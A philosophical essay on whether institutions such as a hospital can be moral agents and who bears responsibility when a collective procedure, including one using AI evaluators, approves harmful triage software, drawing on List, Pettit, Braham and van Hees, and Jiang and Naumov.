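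### Whether the hospital could have done otherwise

Pettit's control condition raises a separate problem. If the members' votes and the charter fix everything the hospital does, the hospital may seem to be what Hess calls a puppet. Hess responds to this worry by arguing that corporations are the source of their own actions, but this leaves largely open whether they could have acted differently.

List tries to fill this gap. He says that an agent has free will if it acts intentionally, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and has causal control over its actions. An agent has causal control, in his sense, if its intention makes the difference to what happens. This means that the action would not have happened without the intention, and still would have happened with the same intention in slightly different circumstances.

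The board of seven shows why he thinks an institution's intention can pass this test when its members' attitudes don't. Suppose the board treats its three findings, each backed by five members, as binding and permits the software. If any one member had voted the other way on all three questions, each finding would still have had at least four votes, so no single member's votes were necessary. Of the 2,097,152 ways seven people can vote on three questions, 262,144 lead to permission, so no particular pattern of votes was necessary either. But the technicians would not have installed the software without the board's resolution to permit it, and they would have installed it whichever members had backed that resolution.

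An individualist could answer that "at least four members accepted each premise" is a fact about members and makes the same difference. List could reply that this fact is the board's own attitude under another description. The example shows that no one person's vote is the cause, but it doesn't require us to count the board as an eighth agent alongside its seven members.

List argues that institutions have alternative possibilities by distinguishing between levels of description. Suppose that just before the vote on fairness in May, every member has decided how to vote. Somebody who knew all seven minds could predict the result. But the board as a body has found only that the software is safe and private, which is compatible with its members having decided five to two in favour or five to two against. List would say that both results are possible for the board, even if only one is possible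 for those particular people.

One objection is that almost anything has open possibilities if we describe it vaguely enough. List answers that we should speak of choice only where treating something as a choosing agent explains it clearly better than the alternatives, which rules out a thermostat. He adds that there is no good reason to think members' choices are fixed, and that the same argument about levels applies to people and their brain cells. If the argument fails, human free will may be in doubt too, so institutions would be no worse off than people.

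The charter is a different kind of constraint because it is part of the hospital, not of its members' private thoughts. If the charter forbids any program to read patients' messages and only a court can change it, the hospital has no choice about scanning and deserves neither praise nor blame for refusing. If the board can amend the charter by a two-thirds vote, it works more like a firm principle. List interprets Martin Luther's supposed words, "Here I stand; I can do no other", as expressing commitment. Luther could have recanted, but only by betraying what he stood for. A board that says "our charter doesn't allow it" may be in the same position.

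Ishtiyaque Haji has argued that it is hard for groups to count as the ultimate originators of what they do. List agrees that no institution controls everything that made it what it is, but no human being does either, so requiring such control doesn't help us decide whom to hold responsible.

A more practical concern is that someone outside an institution may control it. In Arthur Applbaum's account of free moral agency, as Lampert (2021) describes it, an agent isn't free if another person controls its choice of ends. A hospital isn't free in this sense if its owner reverses every decision the owner dislikes, even if its board deliberates well. Lampert disagrees with Applbaum and argues that a formal group agent must be a "wanton", Harry Frankfurt's word for a creature that acts on its desires without caring which desires move it.

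A hospital that rewards staff for closing messages quickly, and never asks whether speed is a good aim, fits that description well. A hospital that stopped rewarding speed after learning that it hurt patients using a second language would fit it less well, because it would have evaluated and rejected one of its own aims. Whether that amounts to caring about its aims depends, again, on whether caring requires feeling.

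Free will in List's sense doesn't make the hospital a moral agent. He thinks great apes probably have it too, but they largely lack the capacity for moral thought, so we don't hold them responsible. His argument removes one objection to institutional responsibility, but the hospital still has to meet Pettit's judgement condition.

### How people judge corporations

Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether ordinary people think corporations have minds. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) asked people to rate sentences about a corporation on a seven-point scale from "sounds weird" to "sounds natural". Sentences saying that the corporation intended, wanted or believed something sounded natural, but those saying that it was feeling something, such as joy, sounded much stranger. People were comfortable with describing a company as "upset about" a court ruling, but not as "feeling upset".

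That comparison has a weakness, because only one of the two sentences mentions a court ruling. Later researchers found that people more readily accept sentences about a company's feelings when the sentences include what the feelings are about. Ratings of how natural a sentence sounds also reflect both how we talk and what we believe. For example, "The market is nervous" sounds natural to almost everybody.

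Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier (2015) compared people's emotional reactions to companies and to individuals, both as wrongdoers and as victims. Companies that did wrong made people angry, but companies that suffered wrongs got little sympathy. Rai and Diermeier attribute this to people seeing companies as "cyborgs", which can think but can't feel. This is close to List's view that institutions are moral agents but not moral patients.

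Mark Plitt and colleagues (2015) scanned participants' brains as they read short stories about the actions of people and of corporations. The two kinds of story produced very similar brain activity, including in regions that people use to think about other minds. But this shows only how readers understand stories, since we would probably find similar activity in someone reading about a talking rabbit.

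These experiments cannot settle whether institutions are moral agents, because they measure attitudes, which can be mistaken. Medieval courts put pigs on trial, and a survey of the spectators might well have found that they thought the pigs guilty. The findings do matter to philosophers who appeal to common sense. List, for example, supports his demand for alternative possibilities partly by saying that ordinary people share it, though he acknowledges that studies of what people think about free will have produced conflicting results. The findings can also help a hospital predict how the public will react to an apology in its own name.

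### When the evaluators are machines

Suppose the hospital replaces its safety, privacy and justice evaluators with three programs, and the human board acts on their verdicts. The hospital might later replace the board with programs too.

List calls group agents and AI systems "two different examples of a similar phenomenon". Although one is made of people and the other of electronics, he applies the same test to both, asking whether we can best explain the system as an agent that chooses and controls its actions. He also says that when a computer runs such a system, free will belongs to the whole system, not the physical device. By the same reasoning, if the hospital chooses, the choice belongs to the hospital, not to its evaluators, so replacing people with programs needn't make a difference.

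Moral responsibility also requires moral cognition, and in *Group Responsibility* List says only that there is no conceptual reason why future robots couldn't meet the conditions. He doesn't claim that current AI systems are responsible for anything. Three programs with fixed cut-offs would fail his test for the same reason as the chess computer. The test is awkward in one respect, because it lets us credit a system with choice if the system is too complex for any other explanation to be practical. A hospital could then look more like an agent just by becoming harder to understand, and a better tool for analysing software might make it look less like one.

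Erskine agrees that moral agents needn't be human, but she treats institutions and machines as separate categories. She thinks some institutions are already moral agents, while present AI systems are tools of the people and states that use them. "Synthetic" moral agents are, in her view, only a future possibility. She warns against assuming that we already have such machines, or that they would resemble us if we did.

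On Erskine's account, the hospital's programs don't become moral agents by doing the work of people inside an institution that is one. The hospital remains responsible as long as it can still deliberate about the programs' verdicts. She worries that relying on AI changes how people deliberate and whether they see themselves as responsible. If the board spends several years approving every verdict without reading it, the hospital may lose the capacities that made it a moral agent, even though its charter and organisation chart haven't changed.

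Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that responsibility in public bodies must stay with people. A democratic bureaucracy is legitimate because citizens can trace its decisions to officials who answer, through their superiors, to elected representatives. Officials can answer for a decision only if they respond to penalties. People respond to penalties partly because they can suffer and because they care about their freedom, income and rank, but a program has nothing comparable to lose.

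They treat AI as part of an organisation's structure, like its rules and records. It can support officials' moral agency without having any of its own, and they don't conclude that public bodies should avoid it. When a system obscures who is responsible, they blame whoever designed the organisation and the technology that way. A public hospital could apply their framework's three rules as follows. Someone must answer for every approval the programs recommend. The staff who use the privacy program must be able to check that it works, for example by running it on a system whose data flows they already know. The hospital shouldn't use the programs where they would undermine public trust in its decisions or its ability to serve patients in the long run.

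The third rule partly protects the variety of moral outlooks among officials, which means one official may question an instruction that another would carry out. Schmitz and Bryson think AI can reduce this variety and make an organisation less able to resist extreme policies. If one program replaces the twenty nurses who read the hospital's messages, no nurse is left to notice that the program always puts the same patients last.

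Schmitz and Bryson say that the law requires a guaranteed response to penalties. An engineer could write a program that becomes stricter whenever the hospital pays a fine, but the engineer could also delete that response, whereas it is much harder to stop a person from minding prison.

These accounts disagree about whether responsibility depends only on what an agent can do, or also on whether anything matters to it. Suppose a program reasons about ethics as well as a good evaluator, revises its aims when it finds them wrong and corrects its mistakes, but feels nothing. It could bear responsibility under List's conditions, and under Erskine's if it really does reflect on its reasons. Schmitz and Bryson would still not let it carry responsibility in a public office. Better performance by AI systems can show that they meet more of List's and Erskine's conditions, but it can't answer Schmitz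 and Bryson's objection, which isn't about how well machines reason.

On Collins's account, a fully automated hospital is the hardest case for anyone who hopes to replace people without changing the institution's moral status. If the hospital has a human board, somebody can be aware of what it has done wrong. If every member is a program without self-awareness, the hospital has no member through whom it could be aware of its wrongdoing, so it becomes a complicated robot, which we don't blame.

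The law could still treat such a hospital as an agent. Fourie proposes separating legal agency from moral agency, because an entity's acts can have legal consequences even if it doesn't meet the demanding conditions for moral agency. He regards the legal agency of corporations as conventional, their moral agency as contested and the moral agency of AI systems as controversial. A legislature could therefore let a patient's family sue the automated hospital while philosophers still disagreed about whether it could be morally guilty.

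## Who is responsible for a wrong collective verdict

When each specialist had the final say on its own question, the hospital permitted the scanning software even though all three evaluators thought it must not do so. Suppose the hospital switches the software on, and on a Friday evening a man writes in halting English that his chest feels tight. The software ranks his message as routine, and on Sunday he has a heart attack. An inquiry finds that the software misses far more emergencies among second-language speakers. The privacy evaluator had called the software unfair, but only the justice evaluator had a say on fairness, and it had cleared the software.

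### The people the family could blame

The justice evaluator is the obvious candidate for blame, because its finding was false. How much blame it deserves depends, as it would for the board, on whether it could have learned the true error rates by asking. Its opposition to the software is no defense, because it objected only for fear that false alarms would swamp the nurses, which has no bearing on how carefully it assessed fairness.

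The privacy evaluator was right about fairness but had no power to decide that question. It could still have stopped the software by falsely reporting a privacy violation. Few people would blame it for refusing to lie, but people might blame it if it withheld its evidence about fairness.

The board chose the rule. Trusting specialists was reasonable, but the board could have foreseen that all three might find no problem on their own question and still oppose the software. It could have required a meeting whenever this happened.

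The director carried out the verdict. If she saw only three favourable findings, she had no reason to hesitate. If she also saw that all three evaluators opposed the software, and she had the power to delay it, she could have prevented the heart attack by asking them why.

All of these people may have at least a partial excuse. If they do, there is a responsibility gap, a harm for which a collective procedure leaves no individual fully responsible. Some philosophers call this a responsibility void, usually when no individual is responsible at all.

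### Does the hospital's responsibility fill the gap?

Pettit argues in "Responsibility Incorporated" that if we blame only individuals, we may assign less blame than the wrong deserves. The evaluators reported honestly and the director followed the rules, but the hospital still ignored three warnings from its own experts. If the hospital meets the conditions for moral agency, we can hold it responsible for ignoring them. Pettit also worries that if nobody could hold groups responsible, people would have an incentive to do harm through a group set up so that no member was fully to blame.

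Frank Hindriks (2009), in *Corporate Responsibility and Judgment Aggregation*, doubts that cases like this one show that a corporation can be responsible when none of its members is. He finds the arguments for that conclusion inconclusive because their proponents give too little attention to how we judge individuals, and in particular neglect the role of a person's flawed assessment of the reasons for and against a decision. He also proposes a way to distribute a corporation's responsibility among its members.

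His criticism is persuasive where an evaluator was careless. The usual argument for a responsibility gap is that nobody wanted the software. But the hospital asked the justice evaluator for a finding on fairness, not for its wishes, and the evaluator can be held responsible for that finding whatever it thought of the final decision.

Hindriks's point doesn't help if every evaluator was careful. András Szigeti gives a different individualist reply in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?*, arguing that judgement aggregation cases leave no deficit of responsibility for the collective to fill. Either somebody is culpable for the harm and we can blame that person, or nobody is culpable and no blame is missing. In the second case, the family may still need help, as they would after a flood.

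But in this case, unlike a flood, three experts said the outcome shouldn't happen. The hospital had their warnings, and its procedure never required anyone to read them together. If the present board designed the procedure, an individualist can blame the board. If the board inherited it from people who retired long ago, each member's share of the blame may be very small, although the hospital could have fixed the fault at any time. Pettit's argument is most convincing in that situation, but it still depends on the hospital being an agent that can bear blame.

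### Whether an evaluator could have done otherwise

Whether there is a gap at all depends on what "responsible" means. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call Pettit's conclusion too quick. Their later paper, *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), explains what they think he overlooks. On their account, an individual is responsible for an outcome under three conditions:

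- Agency: the person can plan, act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
- Causal contribution: the person's act was a necessary part of some set of actual acts that was enough to produce the outcome.
- Avoidance: the person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely, given what they believed, to contribute to the outcome.

Each specialist's favourable finding was necessary for approval, so all three contributed. Each could have avoided contributing, but only by lying and failing the software on its own question. Braham and van Hees consider such strategic voting a reasonable alternative, so they find no responsibility gap in the discursive dilemma. Pettit, as they read him, excludes it and therefore finds one.

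Pettit's view suits the hospital better. If the hospital blamed evaluators for not lying, they would learn to report whatever produced the decision they wanted, and its findings would become useless. Still, evaluators often have honest options that a voting model leaves out, such as sending a colleague the evidence or asking the board to delay.

### Gaps, fragmentation and dictatorship

Responsibility can also be what Braham and van Hees call fragmented, meaning that the people who bear it are responsible for different features of the outcome. Suppose the hospital lets its evaluators vote on whether to scan all messages, only those of enrolled patients, or none. Each votes for a different option. The safety evaluator votes to scan all messages and has the casting vote, so the hospital scans them all.

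| | Vote | Responsible for the hospital scanning messages? | Responsible for there being no enrolment list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | all | yes | yes |
| Privacy evaluator | none | no | yes |
| Justice evaluator | enrolled | yes | no |

The justice evaluator shares responsibility for the scanning, because it helped to defeat "none" when it could have voted for it. It isn't responsible for the lack of a list, because it voted for the only option that would have created one. By the same reasoning, the privacy evaluator shares responsibility for the lack of a list but not for the scanning.

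Braham and van Hees prove that if a procedure has at least three possible outcomes and never produces gaps or fragmentation, it must be a dictatorship, in which one person can force any outcome. The theorem covers committee votes, chains of decisions and uncoordinated choices, but not a single majority vote on whether to permit the software. With only two outcomes, there is only one feature to be responsible for, so responsibility can't fragment. There is no gap either, because anyone who voted with the majority could have voted the other way.

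The proof assumes a procedure with neither gaps nor fragmentation in responsibility. Every feature of the outcome then has someone responsible for it, and whoever is responsible for one feature is responsible for all of them. So an evaluator cleared of responsibility for one feature is cleared of responsibility for the whole outcome.

Suppose an evaluator does all it can to get full scanning chosen. Braham and van Hees assume that this is also its best way to avoid contributing to any other result, so it can't be responsible for the feature "not full scanning". If every evaluator did the same and the hospital still chose something else, nobody would be responsible for that feature, and there would be a gap. A procedure without gaps must therefore let the whole panel force full scanning, and likewise any other option.

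The last step is to find the smallest group that can force a given option. If it had two or more members, they could push for different options while the rest of the panel pushed for yet another. Every possible result would then lead to a contradiction, because it would either leave a gap or show that a smaller group could force an option. The smallest group is therefore one person. Two people can't each have the power to force a different option, so the same person can force every option.

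The theorem shows that some combination of votes produces a gap or fragmentation, but not that this happens often. It also includes every possible feature of an outcome, even ones nobody cares about, although the proof doesn't depend on all of them.

Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than a gap or a dictator. A gap could let culpable managers escape blame, and a dictator loses the benefit of other people's knowledge. They admit that fragmentation has drawbacks too, since it makes blame harder to compare and can make people responsible for results they hate. On their analysis of the 2000 US presidential election, people in Florida who voted for Ralph Nader were responsible for George W. Bush's victory there, because voting for Al Gore would have been less likely to contribute to it.

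Fragmentation seems a minor drawback for the hospital. Its specialists have different jobs, so it makes sense for the justice evaluator to answer for fairness and the privacy evaluator for privacy. Fragmentation would be harder to accept on a board whose members all have the same duties.

### Who could have left somebody able to prevent the harm?

Under a stricter definition, common in artificial intelligence research, a person is responsible only if they could have prevented the harm whatever anyone else did. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) applies this definition to people who each act once, in a fixed order, knowing what those before them did.

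Acting in order can close a responsibility gap, because people who act later may be able to put things right, but it doesn't always do so. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if a board and then the governor both support it. If the board refuses and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither the board nor the governor is responsible under this definition. The governor couldn't overrule the board, and the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency because the governor might have refused.

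Vetoes create the same gap at the hospital. Suppose the hospital needs approval from all three evaluators, who vote in the order safety, privacy, justice. This time the software is good, but the hospital refuses it, and a message about chest pain goes unread until Monday. Nobody can guarantee approval unless the safety and privacy evaluators have both approved.

*Higher-Order Responsibility*, also by Jiang and Naumov (2025), is about who is responsible for the gap itself. A person is second-order responsible if the outcome falls in the gap and they could have guaranteed an outcome that was either harmless or had somebody responsible for it. If nobody could have done that, third-order responsibility applies the same test to the gap that remains.

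| Votes in order | Could anyone have guaranteed approval? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| approve, approve, refuse | yes, the justice evaluator | justice, first order |
| approve, refuse, either | no | privacy, second order |
| refuse, either, either | no | safety, third order |

In the middle row, if the privacy evaluator had approved, the justice evaluator would have been able to guarantee approval, and would have been responsible for any refusal. By refusing, the privacy evaluator removed that possibility, so it is second-order responsible. In the bottom row, the safety evaluator couldn't have prevented the gap by approving, because the privacy evaluator might have refused next. But the safety evaluator's approval would have ensured that somebody was responsible at the first or second order.

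Jiang and Naumov prove that if n people each act once, in turn, and some sequence of choices would have avoided the harm, then at least one person is responsible at some order no higher than n. The reasoning works backwards, as in the table. The last person can avoid the harm if everyone before them has followed that sequence. The second-to-last can therefore ensure that either the harm is avoided or the last person is responsible, and so on back to the start.

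The result guarantees that the hospital can always identify someone responsible, but not that this is the most blameworthy person. The same careless refusal carries third-order responsibility if an evaluator casts it first and first-order responsibility if it casts it last. Most people would judge the two refusals alike, so they might prefer a definition that holds a person responsible if their act guaranteed the harm. Any refusal guarantees that the hospital won't use the software, so this definition holds every evaluator who refused responsible.

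Higher-order responsibility seems more useful for judging whoever designed the procedure. In an example from Jiang and Naumov, a reviewer who neglects a conference paper is responsible for the missing review, but if nobody assigned the paper to a reviewer, the committee chair is second-order responsible. The hospital's board was in the chair's position when it chose a procedure that didn't require anyone to deal with three warnings.

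### How many people should be able to stop a mistake?

When each of the three evaluators has a veto, any one of them could have prevented a wrong approval, so all three are responsible for it. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility and regard it as a defect, because people who share responsibility may each wait for somebody else to act and then blame one another.

In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) treat the same overlap as a protection. A procedure has "k-oversight" if at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. With two-oversight, one faulty or malicious agent can't cause harm unless another also fails to prevent it. They prove that if some way of dividing the decisions among agents achieves k-oversight, k agents are enough, and they give a fast method for finding such a division.

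By this measure, the hospital's vetoes provide three-oversight against wrong approvals and none against wrong refusals. Redistributing the three votes can't close the gap for refusals unless one evaluator casts all three.

Letting the director overrule refusals on appeal would close the gap in responsibility for wrong refusals but open one for wrong approvals. She would be responsible for every wrong refusal she let stand. But if all three evaluators wrongly approved the software, the case would never reach her, and no evaluator could have guaranteed a refusal, since she might have overruled it. Letting her review approvals too would close both gaps, but she would then have the final say on everything.

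This fits an earlier result of Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao, which Jiang and Naumov summarise. When everyone can see what has happened so far, a procedure has no gaps only if every possible course of events includes a point where one agent can guarantee either result. The hospital can reasonably accept a few gaps to avoid giving one person that much power, but it should know where they are. With three votes, it can find them by checking all eight profiles. For large procedures written as logical formulas, Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for gaps belongs to a class of problems for which computer scientists don't expect to find an efficient method.

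### Apology, compensation, reform and punishment

If the hospital is held responsible, it can apologise through a board resolution that states which finding was false and which warnings the hospital ignored. An employee's private regret can't replace this, because the employee can't admit fault for the hospital. The hospital can also pay for the man's care and lost earnings, and reform its procedure, for example by suspending any approval that all three evaluators oppose. A court could also punish it, usually with a fine.

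The main objection to punishing an institution is that the punishment falls on innocent people. The privacy evaluator gave the right answer on fairness, and most of the staff had never heard of the software. If a public hospital pays a fine of £500,000, it may have to do without ten nurses for a year, and the patients who lose care as a result had even less to do with the decision.

Defenders of corporate punishment point out that prison also hurts a guilty person's children. The comparison is weak because the parent still suffers the punishment, whereas only people can suffer a hospital's losses. A more convincing argument is that members who share in an organisation's gains should share in its losses. That may justify fining a company whose shareholders profited from neglecting safety, but not a fine that falls on a public hospital's patients.

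Compensation is easier to defend, because the money goes to the person who was hurt, and somebody has to bear the cost of the injury. Compulsory reform is easier still to defend, because it protects future patients. A fine makes most sense when managers would otherwise treat compensation as a business expense. None of these measures should replace blame for careless individuals.

English courts used to convict a company of manslaughter only if a person senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was personally guilty. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The manslaughter case against the ferry company collapsed because prosecutors could not prove that anyone senior enough was guilty.

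The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 changed the test. An organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. The way senior management runs or organises those activities must be a substantial element of the breach. The court can impose an unlimited fine, and it can order the organisation to fix the problem and publicise its conviction. Courts can't convict individuals as accessories to this offence, but prosecutors can still charge them with ordinary manslaughter.

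If the man had died, one honest mistake by the justice evaluator wouldn't have made the hospital guilty under this act. The prosecution would have had a better case if senior managers had designed a procedure that discarded written warnings and kept using it after earlier patients were hurt. It would still have had to show that the hospital fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect of it.

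### Which procedures leave reasons to contest

The family can challenge a decision only if they can find out why the hospital made it. The procedures differ a great deal in what they record:

| Procedure | What the record contains | What the family can challenge |
|---|---|---|
| One vote on the conclusion | votes for and against | the decision, but no stated reason |
| Majority vote on each premise | findings on safety, privacy and fairness | each finding, though perhaps nobody accepted all of them |
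| Unanimity on each premise | every objection, as a finding of the hospital | each objection, though most evaluators may have rejected it |
| Expert rights | one finding from each specialist | each finding, with a named person to answer for it |
| Distance-based rule | the nearest consistent answers | each finding, though a tie-breaker may have chosen it |
| Weighted scores | scores and weights | the weights, but not the grounds for a score |
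| Arbiter using arguments | the arguments, which ones prevailed, and the priorities | any argument, and the ranking of values |

An arbiter leaves the most useful record if the arguments included the evaluators' real reasons. A plausible explanation that a language model writes after the decision doesn't meet that requirement. Expert rights make it easiest to find who made a particular mistake, but they can also hide the experts' opposition to the decision. A record of the three binding findings would show the family that specialists had found the software safe, private and fair, and which specialist had made each finding. The family wouldn't learn the most important fact, that all three specialists had opposed the software, unless the hospital had also kept the answers that its rule ignored.
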